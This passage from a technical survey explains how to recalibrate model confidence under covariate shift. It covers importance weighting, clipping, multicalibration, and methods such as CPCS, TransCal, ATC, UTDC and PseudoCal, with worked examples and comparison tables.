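| Difficulty only | 3 | 171 | 0.60 |
| Spelling only | 9 | 49 | 0.80 |
| None | 1 | 400 | 0.80 |

Including spelling in the weights keeps the estimate centred on the right value but wastes most of the data, because ten of the 400 questions, all hard and in British spelling, carry two thirds of the total weight. Leaving spelling out avoids this by averaging the weights over the two spellings, but leaving difficulty out makes the estimate wrong. The effective sample size can't be used to choose which features to include, because it is highest when there is no correction at all.

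Rich features tend to leave little overlap between the domains, while poor ones may omit what determines correctness. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature can never raise the effective sample size in the large-sample limit. In their worked example, the source and target are normal distributions in d independent features, and each feature's mean differs by λ standard deviations. The effective sample size is then a fraction exp(−dλ²) of the actual sample size. With a shift of half a standard deviation, this is 78% for one feature and 8% for ten. For 384 features, the size of the embeddings that Lin and colleagues use, it is effectively zero. Real embeddings do not shift equally in every direction, but Lin and colleagues warn that density ratios can become highly unbalanced even in a space of that size.

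One remedy is to keep only the features that help predict the outcome. Maia Polo and Vicente tested this on ten tabular datasets, most of which they padded with random noise to 32 features. They split the data so that the effective sample size was below 1%. Selecting features before estimating the weights gave lower errors than weighting on all the features, often even when the all-feature weights were the true ones. The spread of the weights was therefore a bigger problem than the difficulty of estimating them.

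Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, learn a summary of each input instead of selecting features. A neural network trained on labeled source data produces the summary, a domain classifier estimates the weights from it, and a final predictor uses those weights. Across six datasets, this method had the highest average target accuracy of the four variants they compared. They also prove that, if the summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome, the rate at which the error in the estimated weights shrinks depends on the number of features in the summary rather than the much larger number of original features.

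For recalibration, the outcome to predict would be whether the model's answer is right. The weakness of this remedy is that source labels show only which features matter in the source. If nearly all the source questions about tenancy concern one country, the country hardly affects correctness there, and a selection method may drop that feature. If the target covers many countries, the chance of a right answer given the remaining features would then differ between source and target. The error bound of Jiao and colleagues has terms for lost information and for this mismatch, but ungraded target inputs do not show how large those terms are.

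Park and colleagues instead train the features so that a domain classifier cannot tell the two domains apart. This lowers the weights and encourages overlap. If it succeeded completely, however, every weight would be 1, and the recalibration would rely on the chance of a right answer, given the new features, being the same in both domains.

The choice among standard embedding models and classifiers may not matter much. Lin and colleagues used the weights to decide how many candidate answers to include for a question, and got similar results with three embedding models and three types of classifier. But all three embedding models represent the general meaning of a text, so they could all miss the same causes of error.

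### Clipping and flattening

The simplest way to control large weights is to *clip* them, replacing every weight above a threshold θ with θ. The largest weights belong to the inputs that are most typical of the target relative to the source, so clipping moves the estimate back towards the source. In the first row of the table, clipping the weight of 27 to 9 raises the effective sample size from 21 to 44. It also raises the estimated accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68, because the clipped questions are all hard.

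In general, if u is the modified weight, the bias in the expected loss is Eₛ[(u − w) · ℓ]. A threshold helps if it reduces the error from variance by more than this bias adds. That is more likely when the large weights come from a poor classifier than when they are accurate. In a simulation where Cortes and colleagues knew the true weights, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. They got better results by sorting the weights into groups of similar size and giving every example the average weight of its group. The number of groups can range from one, which makes all the weights equal, to one per example, which keeps the original weights. Cross-validation selected a number in between, and the error fell faster than with the original weights.

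Flattening raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, as in Shimodaira's compromise. Wang and colleagues learn that power from the data. Uchiyama and colleagues flattened the weights for a purely numerical reason. They reduced CLIP's scaling factor from almost 100 to 10 because larger values caused overflow. That reduction is equivalent to raising each weight to the power 0.1. An image that should count 1,000 times as much as another then counts only twice as much, so most of the correction disappears.

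### When the weights are nearly equal

The estimated weights can be close to 1, and the effective sample size close to n, both when the domains hardly differ and when they do not overlap at all.

Suppose a domain classifier perfectly separates equal numbers of source and target inputs, giving half of the source inputs an output of 0.001 and the other half 0.002. The weights are then about 0.001 and 0.002, or about 0.67 and 1.33 after dividing by their mean. The effective sample size is 90% of n, so the weights look harmless even though no source example resembles the target.

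The check is the domain classifier's AUROC on held-out inputs, which measures how well the classifier ranks target inputs above source inputs.

| Situation | AUROC of the domain classifier | Mean weight before normalising | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift in the chosen features | about 0.5 | about 1 | close to n |
| Shift with overlap | between 0.5 and 1 | about 1 | lower, depending on the shift |
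| Complete separation | about 1 | usually well below 1 | anywhere from 1 to n |

In Afrin and Shihab's study of language-model judges, for instance, the median AUROC was 1.0 while the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The mean weight before normalising is a useful but less reliable second check. A strongly regularised classifier keeps its outputs moderate, so it might separate the domains perfectly with outputs of 0.3 and 0.7, and its source weights would average 0.43.

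Complete separation can also produce extreme weights instead of equal ones. Cortes and colleagues describe two normal distributions whose means are very far apart. With the true ratio, every source weight is almost zero, and after normalising, a single example dominates the others. Whether separation gives equal or extreme weights depends on the estimator and on any clipping.

An AUROC of 0.5 is reassuring only about the features the classifier received. The target questions could still be harder, as in the earlier example of weights based on topic alone.

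### Preparing for many possible weightings

*Multicalibration* avoids estimating the weights for any particular target. It starts from a collection H of functions of the input, which could include topic indicators or a range of plausible weightings. A predictor f(x) of the chance of a right answer is multicalibrated on the source if

Eₛ[h(X) · (Y − f(X)) | f(X)] = 0 for every h in H.

If H contains only the constant function 1, this is ordinary calibration. With more functions, the predictor must be calibrated under every weighting in H. The fitting algorithm searches the graded source examples for a function h in H and a prediction level at which the average of h · (Y − f) is far from zero. It adjusts the predictions at that level and repeats the search until every such average is within a tolerance of zero.

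Under covariate shift with true weight function w, the target accuracy at score f is Eₜ[Y | f] = Eₛ[w·Y | f] / Eₛ[w | f]. If w belongs to H, the condition gives Eₛ[w·Y | f] = f · Eₛ[w | f], so Eₜ[Y | f] = f. The predictor is then calibrated on the target without an estimate of w.

H could contain one indicator for the easy questions and one for the hard questions. The predictor would then have to return 0.9 for easy questions and 0.5 for hard ones, which is right for any mix of the two. Multicalibration therefore requires a predictor that uses features of the question as well as the score.

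In 2022, Kim and colleagues used the term *universal adaptability* for a related guarantee about averages, such as overall accuracy on a new population. *HappyMap* (2023) restates this guarantee to mean that the predictor's estimate of the average is competitive with the estimate from the best reweighting function in the chosen collection. A weaker condition, *multi-accuracy*, is enough for this and does not require the errors to vanish at each prediction level. *Multi-CATE* (2024) contrasts the approach with the many methods that require the shift to be known at estimation time. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory to show that, under covariate shift, a predictor that is multicalibrated on the source can remain approximately multicalibrated on the target.

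Choosing the collection of functions H is difficult in the same way as choosing a representation. A small H may leave out the weighting that the target requires, but testing every function in a large H at every prediction level takes more graded source answers. Covariate shift and overlap must still hold.

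## Temperature scaling on weighted source examples

In 2020, Park and colleagues, Pampari and Ermon and Wang and colleagues each combined importance weights with temperature scaling. They worked mainly with image classifiers and followed the same basic procedure:

1. Hold out some graded source examples that the network did not see in training.
2. Train a domain classifier on the network's internal features and convert its outputs into weights.
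3. Choose the temperature that gives the smallest weighted loss on the held-out source examples.
4. Divide the logits of every target example by that temperature.

Weighting the source examples changes the fitted temperature, but one temperature still applies to the whole target domain, so two target inputs with the same logits get the same confidence. The methods differ in the loss they minimise and in how they handle unreliable weights.

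| Method | Loss on source examples | Treatment of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CPCS (Park and colleagues) | Squared error | A ceiling on the weights, and features that both domains share |
| Weighted temperature or Platt scaling (Pampari and Ermon) | Log loss | Normalising, usually with shared features |
| TransCal (Wang and colleagues) | Weighted ECE | A learned exponent and two control variates |

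### CPCS and its error bound

Park and colleagues derived their method from an upper bound on the calibration error in the target domain. Later papers call it CPCS, short for "calibrated prediction with covariate shift".

Let g(x) be the calibrated probability for input x. The expected squared error on the target equals Eₛ[w · (g − y)²], but the true weight w is unknown. Park and colleagues therefore split w into the estimate ŵ and the difference w − ŵ. They can calculate the part with ŵ from source labels. The part with w − ŵ is at most half the unweighted squared error plus half the mean squared error of the weights, which in turn depends on the accuracy of the domain classifier. If no weight exceeds U, this gives

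target calibration error ≤ Eₛ[(ŵ(x) + ½) · (g(x) − y)²] + (1 + U)⁴ · E[(ĉ(x) − c(x))²].

The error on the left is the mean squared gap between each stated probability and the actual accuracy at that probability. On the right, c(x) is the true chance that x, drawn from an equal mixture of the two domains, came from the target, and ĉ(x) is the domain classifier's estimate of it.

With U = 10, the constant (1 + U)⁴ is 14,641. The last term is then below 0.01 only if the classifier's probabilities have a root-mean-square error below about 0.0008. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee anything useful in practice.

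It does suggest a way to fit the temperature in two steps, because the last term depends only on the domain classifier. First, Park and colleagues train the domain classifier on features from the network's second-to-last layer and fit a temperature for it too. Second, they hold the weights fixed and choose the model temperature that minimizes the first term on held-out source examples. The constant 14,641 affects neither step, and U matters only as a ceiling on the weights.

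Adding ½ to each weight fits the temperature to a mixture of two parts target and one part source. In the example of easy and hard questions, where the source accuracy is 0.80 and the target accuracy is 0.60, the weights of 1/3 and 3 become 5/6 and 3.5. The estimated accuracy is then 0.67, even though the original weights are exact. The proof also assumes that the squared error is at most 1. This holds for a single probability of being right, but the squared error summed over all class probabilities can reach 2. The added constant would then have to be 1 instead of ½, and the estimate in the example would be 0.70.

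### Features that both domains share

Park and colleagues add a layer that transforms the network's features to increase the overlap between the domains. They train it together with a predictor, which learns the source labels from the transformed features, and a domain classifier, which learns to distinguish the domains. The layer is trained to make the predictor more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate.

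After this training, they freeze the layer and train the domain classifier again on the new features to get the weights. They then fit a temperature for the new predictor. The answers still come from the original network, but the confidence scores come from the new predictor. Part of any improvement from this step therefore comes from retraining rather than from the calibrator.

The training can be unstable. Park and colleagues use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the domain classifier during training, and they stop early if the classifier becomes too confident. They need these safeguards because they have no target labels to check the new features against.

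Shared features can also remove information needed to compute the weights. In the running example, a domain classifier that sees only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.75. Shared features would have to remove the information about difficulty to lower the AUROC to 0.5, and the estimated target accuracy would then return to 0.80. Training the predictor on source labels helps preserve this information only to the extent that difficulty helps predict those labels.

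Pampari and Ermon use shared features in most of their tests on real data. They accept that these features can reduce the difference between the domains but not eliminate it, and they do not expect the weighted calibrator to match one fitted on target labels.

### Where weighting helped and where it hurt

Park and colleagues tested CPCS on three digit datasets and on images of office objects. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, while SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The office images come from Amazon product pages, a DSLR camera and a webcam. The table gives the average target ECE over ten runs, in percent.

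| Source → target | Classification error | Raw scores | Source temperature | Weights alone | Shared features and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 47.44 | 42.43 | 36.89 | 7.68 | 10.58 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 34.14 | 33.94 | 28.63 | 26.08 | 21.59 |
| MNIST → USPS | 22.52 | 21.26 | 12.16 | 15.92 | 10.85 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 70.41 | 59.96 | 10.28 | 25.47 | 8.57 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 70.05 | 35.09 | 66.21 | 65.89 | 21.25 |

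Weighting alone worked best from USPS to MNIST, where it reduced ECE from 36.89% to 7.68%. Park and colleagues say the largest gains come when the target is similar to the source but more varied. From MNIST to SVHN, weighting alone raised ECE from 10.28% to 25.47%. These two datasets probably overlap too little for weighting to help, since hardly any handwritten digits look like photographs of house numbers.

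The MNIST-to-SVHN results also varied widely between runs. With weights alone, the ECE had a standard deviation of 8.98 percentage points, even though the runs used the same data and differed only in the random choices made in training. Most source examples had weights close to zero, and the few large weights changed greatly from one run to the next. For MNIST-to-USPS, the weights varied even more, but the ECE was steadier. Park and colleagues suggest that when more of the source examples are relevant, the errors in the weights average out.

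The failure was different when DSLR images were the source. With a temperature fitted on 74 held-out source images, the network's average confidence on Amazon images was about 96%, but it classified only 30% of them correctly. Weighting the source images made almost no difference. Shared features without weights reduced ECE from 66.21% to 21.39%, so nearly all of the improvement in the last column came from the new predictor. The original ECE was entirely overconfidence, but the error left after the full procedure was mostly underconfidence, with overconfidence accounting for only about 4 of the 21 points.

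### Effects of shift, sample size and noise

Pampari and Ermon minimise the weighted log loss, which needs no bound and adds nothing to the weights. They first tested this with exact weights on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In one test, the two classes had a ratio of 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target. Source images of the first class therefore got a weight of 4, and those of the second got 1/4. The raw scores had an ECE of 13.4% on the target. A temperature fitted on unweighted source images reduced it only to 12.4%, while the weighted fit reduced it to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% from fitting on target labels.

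Changing the class proportions is a label shift. It is also a covariate shift if each image determines its class, because the probability of each class given the image then stays the same. But the test is easier than the real problem, because someone without target labels would not know the class proportions needed to calculate the weights.

They then varied one condition at a time:

- **Shift.** They kept the source ratio at 8 to 1 and moved the target ratio further away. The unweighted fit got steadily worse relative to a fit on target labels, but the weighted fit kept up with it.
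- **Sample size.** With very few held-out source examples, the weighted fit could be worse than the unweighted one.
- **Noise.** They added random noise to the exact weights. With enough noise, the weighted fit was worse than using the raw scores.

A large shift was therefore manageable when the weights were exact and there were enough source examples. On real data, a large shift also tends to make the weights harder to estimate, so the size of the shift and the accuracy of the weights rarely vary separately.

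Pampari and Ermon's results with estimated weights were mixed. Their largest test used Office-Home, which has images of objects in 65 categories and four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs). Each style can serve as source or target, which gives twelve pairs. They first adapted the network to the target with CDAN, a method that trains shared features. The raw scores had an average ECE of 10.3% across the pairs. The next table shows the average ECE for each calibrator.

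| Calibrator | Unweighted source | Weighted source | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 13.4% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 9.6% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

Weighting improved Platt scaling in eleven of the twelve pairs and made no difference in the other. It improved temperature scaling in six pairs and made it worse in the other six. The Platt scaling here is a regression on the probabilities of all 65 classes, so it has many more parameters than the two-parameter version for a single score. The unweighted fit therefore probably overfit the source, which left more error for the weights to correct.

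On the office objects, weighted temperature scaling reduced ECE from 13.6% to 3.9% when webcam images were the source and Amazon images the target, but raised it from 4.5% to 8.1% when the two were swapped. Pampari and Ermon suggest that the domain classifier overfitted because there were far fewer webcam images than Amazon ones. They normalised the weights but did not clip or flatten them.

### TransCal and the weighted ECE

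Wang and colleagues found that adapting a network to a target domain often raised both its accuracy and its calibration error. On Office-Home, networks adapted with newer methods were more accurate than one trained only on source images, but also had higher ECE. Their method, TransCal, fits a temperature to the adapted network by minimising an estimate of its ECE on the target domain.

They prefer ECE to the Brier score because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and ranking. They also avoid log loss because it can overemphasize very small probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, but they argue that this matters less here because temperature scaling cannot change the network's answers.

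The equality between weighted source loss and target loss does not cover ECE, because ECE averages over the answers in each bin before taking the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Wang and colleagues apply the equality to ECE anyway, so their conclusion that the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of target ECE when the weights are the true ones does not follow.

The order of these steps matters. In the running example, 400 source answers have a score of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the unweighted gap is zero. Multiplying that gap by any weight still gives zero, although the true gap on the target is 0.20. Averaging the absolute error of each answer doesn't work either, because minimising that average would make the model overconfident. If 7 of 10 answers are right, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average absolute error of 0.42, while a confidence of 1.0 gives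 0.30.

The equality does cover the quantity inside the absolute value. For fixed bins, one can therefore weight the answers first and take the absolute value afterwards:

weighted ECE = Σₘ | (1/n) · Σ_{i in Bₘ} wᵢ · (yᵢ − g(sᵢ)) |

In the example, the weighted number of right answers is 240 and the total weighted confidence is 320, so the gap is 80/400 = 0.20, as it should be.

Even this version is biased in finite samples. Random errors cancel in an ordinary average, but taking absolute values makes them all positive. If a calibrator returns the correct 0.60 in the example, the weighted accuracy still has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the estimated ECE is about 3 points on average even though the true value is zero. The bias shrinks with more data and grows with the number of bins and the spread of the weights. Dong and colleagues describe a similar problem with their binned loss.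 Calculating it on small batches of training data biases the gradient, because the average of several norms generally differs from the norm of the average.

### Learning the exponent

Wang and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ. They choose λ and the temperature jointly to minimize the estimated ECE. This avoids setting a clipping threshold by hand.

Their justification is a bound similar to that of Park and colleagues, in which the error of the weights grows with their maximum, M. However, M is an upper bound on the true ratio between the domains, which flattening the estimated weights does not change. A smaller maximum among the estimates therefore does not prove that they are more accurate.

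A more serious flaw in the search is that changing λ changes the mixture of inputs for which the ECE is estimated. The smallest estimate may come from a mixture that is easy to calibrate and unlike the target.

The model from the earlier example is 90% accurate on answers it scores 0.9 and 40% accurate on answers it scores 0.1, and no single temperature can match both accuracies. If 80% of the source answers but only 40% of the target answers have a score of 0.9, the correct weights are 0.5 for answers with that score and 3 for the others. The table shows the temperature that minimises the resulting weighted ECE for two values of λ.

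| λ | 0.9 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Estimated ECE | True target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1 (correct weights) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A joint search selects λ = 0 because that value gives the smallest estimated error, 0.06. This discards the correct weights, and the estimate is only one third of the true error. It happens even with unlimited data, so the cause is the selection rule, not noise.

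Flattening the weights can also lower the estimated error simply by reducing their total. With λ = 1/2, flattening the weights of 1/3 and 3 for the easy and hard questions lowers their average from 1 to 0.87. Unless they are normalised again, the estimated error falls by 13% even if the calibrator has not improved.

Wang and colleagues show that the λ that minimizes the estimated error differs between tasks. Checking whether those values are good would require comparing them with the true target error. A safer rule would be to fit a temperature for each λ, then compare the temperatures on separate source examples using the unflattened weights. In the table, this would give 0.18 and 0.12, so the rule would select λ = 1. The comparison would be noisy when the weights are very uneven, which is the problem flattening was meant to solve.

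### Two control variates

A *control variate* is a quantity whose true average is known and which varies together with the estimate of interest. If its average in the sample is too high or too low, one can correct the estimate accordingly. For an estimate u and a control variate t with known average τ, the corrected estimate is

u* = u − (Cov(u, t) / Var(t)) · (t − τ).

If u and t have a correlation of ρ, the variance of u* is 1 − ρ² times that of u. A correlation of 0.6, for example, reduces the variance by 36%.

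The first control variate in TransCal is the average weight, which should be 1. For example, if the sample average is 1.1 and the estimated ECE tends to rise by 0.5 for each unit increase in average weight, the correction subtracts 0.05. The second control variate is the model's accuracy on the source. Wang and colleagues use the model's average confidence on the source as its expected value, since the two are equal for a calibrated model. They apply the corrections one after the other.

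Both of the averages assumed to be known may be wrong. Flattened weights average less than 1 (0.87 in the example), so with the same slope of 0.5, the correction would add about 0.07 to the estimate however large the sample. Dividing the flattened weights by their mean would remove this bias, but their sample average would then always be exactly 1, leaving nothing to correct. The second average is valid only if the model is already calibrated on the source. If the model's average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.80, the 0.10 difference is not sampling error, and correcting for it introduces another bias.

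### Results on images and product reviews

Despite these problems, TransCal did well in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues compared it with CPCS and source temperature scaling on Office-Home, using networks adapted with CDAN. They also tested it on classifying Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances as positive or negative. The oracle temperature is fitted on target labels. All figures are average ECE in percent.

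| Test | Raw scores | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, average as printed | 26.8 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| Office-Home, all twelve pairs | 27.9 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| Amazon reviews, twelve pairs | 16.7 | 9.2 | not tested | 5.9 | 2.2 |

The printed average for Office-Home leaves out some of the pairs, so the second row averages all twelve using the paper's results. The order of the methods stays the same, but TransCal's advantage over source temperature scaling falls from 3.3 to 2.5 points. TransCal had the lower ECE in eight of the twelve pairs, but it was clearly worse from product pictures to clip art, at 40.4% against 32.9%. CPCS was worse than source temperature scaling in eight pairs.

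The raw ECE here is almost three times the 10.3% that Pampari and Ermon reported for the same images, network type and adaptation method. The networks in the two papers were evidently trained differently, so their calibrated figures are not comparable.

On the reviews, TransCal beat source temperature scaling in ten pairs, tied in one and lost in one. The largest improvements came when a classifier trained on reviews of electronics or kitchen appliances was applied to reviews of books or DVDs. For instance, the source temperature raised ECE from 11.3% to 17.1% when going from electronics to books, while TransCal reduced it to 7.7%.

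Wang and colleagues also tested TransCal with parts removed. Over the twelve Office-Home pairs, the average ECE was 15.6% for the full method, 16.9% without the learned exponent, and 20.0% without the control variates. The version without control variates, which is weighted ECE with a learned exponent, did worse than source temperature scaling. The control variates may have helped by reducing noise, but they also shift the objective, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

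A test with another adaptation method, MDD, gives some evidence that the control variates reduce noise. In adapting from art to product pictures, using both control variates reduced the standard deviation of ECE from 2.46 to 0.81 points. The average ECE fell only from 12.1% to 11.4%, and was lower, at 9.6%, with the correction for the average weight alone.

TransCal also lowered the Brier score, which it does not directly minimise. On six Office-Home pairs with MDD, the average was 0.534 with source temperature scaling, 0.506 with TransCal and 0.493 with the oracle. Because temperature scaling leaves the answers unchanged, the lower score reflects better probabilities. Wang and colleagues caution that the method may fail if the domains remain very different after adaptation or if either dataset is small. They also leave open whether it works under label shift.

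### Later comparisons

TransCal did less well in later tests. Dong and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on two of the three digit datasets and tested them on the third. With USPS as the target, TransCal gave an ECE about one percentage point lower than source temperature scaling did for all three network types. With SVHN as the target, it reduced ECE from 68.1% to 59.4% for one network and from 77.2% to 72.9% for another, but raised it from 61.3% to 63.7% for the third. Calibration with target labels gave an ECE below 3% in every case, so most of the error remained after TransCal.

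Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested CPCS and TransCal on sentiment classifiers built from the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. He used film reviews from two websites and business reviews from Yelp. For each pair of datasets he drew 100 samples of 250 reviews, moving gradually from all source to all target, to show how the methods behave under small shifts as well as a complete change of domain. He compared them with calibrators he adapted from methods for estimating class shares and predicting accuracy. Across all his experiments, which also covered those two tasks and label shift, methods adapted from one task to another often matched the specialised methods and sometimes beat them.

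Penso reran CPCS and TransCal on Office-Home using the TransCal code. On average, both had a higher calibration error than a temperature fitted on unweighted source images.

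## Fitting the calibrator on the target inputs themselves

CPCS and TransCal fit a temperature using source scores and source labels. Other methods fit it on the target scores directly. These methods can compute the model's average confidence on the target inputs at any temperature, but they don't have the labels to compute its accuracy, so each uses a substitute for it.

Penso and Goldberger (2024) point out in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* that fitting the calibrator on target inputs doesn't require grading every answer. ECE depends on correctness only through the share of right answers in each bin. If a bin holds 100 target answers with an average confidence of 0.90 and 70 of them are right, the average confidence is 20 percentage points too high, whichever 70 they are.

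Estimating that share correctly for every bin is still as hard as calibration, as Moreo proves for classifiers with two classes. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a perfect calibrator would also predict accuracy perfectly. Conversely, applying a perfect predictor of accuracy to each group of answers with the same score would give the calibrated confidence for that score. For example, if it predicted 70% accuracy for the answers scored 0.9, their calibrated confidence would be 0.7. Moreo shows that both problems are also equivalent to estimating the share of each class in unlabeled data.

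The proof requires the right accuracy at every score, but practical methods usually estimate a single accuracy for all the target inputs. That is enough to set one parameter, such as a temperature. If a model gives every target answer a score of 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 65%, a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the score to 0.65. But the overall accuracy doesn't show how accuracy varies with the score.

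### Average thresholded confidence

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates overall accuracy from the scores. It sets a threshold so that the share of source scores above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target scores above the same threshold is the estimate of target accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 graded source answers right. The threshold is set so that 200 of those answers score below it, say at 0.72. If 350 of 1,000 target answers score below 0.72, the estimated target accuracy is 65%.

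The threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The source answers might look like this:

| Source answers | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.72 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Score above 0.72 | 720 | 80 | 800 |

The share above the threshold equals the accuracy because the 80 right answers below it offset the 80 wrong ones above it. For the target estimate to be exact, the same balance has to hold there:

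Pₜ(S < t and right) = Pₜ(S ≥ t and wrong).

Even a mild shift can upset this balance. Suppose accuracy stays at 40% below the threshold and 90% above it, and only the mix of scores changes. The model then gets 140 of the 350 low-scoring target answers right and 585 of the 650 high-scoring ones. Its accuracy is 72.5%, but ATC's estimate is still 65%. A calibrator that returned 0.4 below the threshold and 0.9 above it would need no correction, and lowering its confidence to match the estimate would make it underconfident. In this example, ATC is accurate only if the target answers are also less accurate than source answers with similar scores. Tomani and colleagues found that this is common with distorted images.

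The ATC estimate can also be too high. If a model still names last year's leader with a score of 0.95 after an election has replaced that leader, the answer is wrong but the score is unchanged, so the estimate does not fall.

Penso and Goldberger compared ATC with two other estimators. Their default was a regression method, which makes 50 altered copies of the source image set, using changes such as cropping, flipping and blurring. It measures the model's accuracy on each copy and the copy's distance from the original set, fits a straight line of accuracy against distance, and uses the line to estimate accuracy at the target set's distance. The other estimator, *projection norm*, trains a new model on the old model's target predictions and uses the difference between the two models' parameters to predict the error. On Office-Home, the average errors in estimated accuracy were 3.3 percentage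 points for regression, 5.1 for ATC and 6.3 for projection norm. On VisDA, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs, ATC was the most accurate, with an average error of 3.5 points.

### UTDC: one ratio for every bin

Penso and Goldberger's calibration method, UTDC (unsupervised target domain calibration), turns the overall estimate into an accuracy for each bin:

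1. Measure the model's accuracy on the source and estimate its accuracy on the target.
2. Sort the graded source answers by confidence, divide them into 15 bins of equal size and measure the accuracy of each bin.
3. Multiply each of these accuracies by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy.
4. Sort the target answers by confidence and divide them into 15 equal bins too.
5. Try a range of temperatures and keep the one that brings the average confidence of the target bins closest to the accuracies from step 3.

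The method pairs bins by rank. It compares the most confident fifteenth of the target answers with the most confident fifteenth of the source answers, even if their scores differ.

The table shows an example with five bins, in which accuracy is 80% on the source and 65% on the target. The ratio is 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81.

| Bin | Lowest confidence | 2 | 3 | 4 | Highest confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
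| Source accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| UTDC's estimate for the target | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A possible true accuracy | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the extra errors are mostly among answers the model already had little confidence in. UTDC gets the average confidence right but is 21 points too high in the lowest bin and 17 points too low in the highest. Someone who acts only on the most confident answers would find them far more reliable than their calibrated scores suggest.

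A single ratio fails in other ways too. If the target is easier than the source, the ratio exceeds 1, and a ratio of 1.1 would give the highest bin an impossible accuracy of 110%. The ratio also varies by score in the earlier example, where test makers discard half of the right answers. The odds of a right answer halve at every score, so accuracy falls from 95% to 90% at one score (a ratio of 0.95) and from 50% to 33% at another (a ratio of 0.67). Penso and Goldberger plot accuracy by bin for one transfer, from clip art to product pictures, as evidence for a constant ratio.

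### How well UTDC worked

The next table gives the average adaptive ECE, in percent, for networks adapted with a variant of CDAN. UTDC used the regression estimator. The Office-Home figures cover nine of the twelve pairs, excluding the three whose source is everyday photographs.

| Dataset | Raw scores | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | UTDC | UTDC, true accuracy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
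| Office-Home | 31.34 | 16.73 | 24.36 | 22.09 | 7.93 | 7.24 | 5.22 |
| Office-31 | 13.88 | 12.82 | 14.54 | 14.03 | 3.84 | 3.79 | 2.71 |
| VisDA | 29.88 | 23.38 | 26.88 | 36.71 | 3.85 | 2.57 | 2.21 |

Two averages in the paper do not match the results behind them. For UTDC with the true accuracy on Office-31, the paper prints 7.13, but the six results average 3.79. For source temperature scaling on VisDA, it prints 34.29, but the results for the three adaptation methods average 22.86. The raw average is 31.63, so the printed 34.29 makes source calibration look harmful when it helped.

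UTDC minimises an estimate of the same measure that the table reports, which could favour it, but the methods rank in the same order on the Brier score, summed over all classes. On Office-Home, this score was 0.74 for the raw scores, 0.69 for TransCal, 0.65 for source temperature scaling, 0.62 for UTDC and 0.61 for the oracle.

The fitted temperatures explain most of the gap. The oracle temperature averaged 2.86 on Office-Home, and UTDC's averaged 2.50. Source temperature scaling averaged 1.87, TransCal 1.57 and CPCS 1.46, so all three left the network too confident. On the transfer from product pictures to clip art, CPCS fitted a temperature of 0.50, which raises confidence further, although the oracle temperature was 3.49. Its ECE on that task was 49%, compared with 40% for the raw scores.

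The same pairs also show that UTDC can calibrate poorly even when it uses the true target accuracy. On the transfer from product pictures to everyday photographs, its ECE with the true accuracy was 10.8 to 14.6% across three adaptation methods, while the oracle's stayed below 2.4%. Since the overall accuracy was correct, most of this error probably comes from how UTDC spreads that accuracy over the bins. With the CDAN variant, CPCS did better on this transfer, with an ECE of 6.3%.

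Penso and Goldberger varied the ratio for the transfer from art to clip art. The ECE fell as the ratio approached its true value, where it nearly matched the oracle, and UTDC beat the other methods over a range of ratios around that value. Results with the three accuracy estimators give a rough measure of this tolerance. Averaged over the adaptation methods on Office-Home, the ECE was 6.2% with the true accuracy, 8.7% with regression, 10.1% with ATC and 11.6% with projection norm. Each extra point of error in the estimated accuracy therefore added a little under one point of ECE. This is about what one would expect, since the fit moves the average confidence towards the wrong accuracy.

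Penso and Goldberger also offer an explanation for why importance weighting failed on these images. For the transfer from art to clip art, they used a domain classifier to sort the held-out source images by similarity to the target, then split them into five groups. The network was about equally accurate on all five groups and much less accurate on the target, so giving more weight to the target-like images could hardly lower the estimated accuracy. Penso and Goldberger conclude that the assumption behind importance weighting is wrong. Their test covers only one transfer and one set of weights, so it is safer to conclude that, in this case, either the features that distinguished the domains were not the ones that made source images hard, or the source had no images as hard as the target's.

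### PseudoCal: mixing pairs of target images

Instead of estimating accuracy, one can make a substitute target set that comes with labels. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Calibration*, do this by mixing target images. Their method, PseudoCal, uses no source data at all:

1. Let the model classify every target image.
2. Pair images that have different predicted labels, such as a "mug" and a "lamp".
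3. Blend each pair pixel by pixel, with 65% of the first image and 35% of the second, and give the blend the first image's predicted label.
4. Let the model classify the blends. An answer counts as right if it matches the label from step 3.
5. Fit a temperature to these answers by ordinary temperature scaling, and use it for the real target images.

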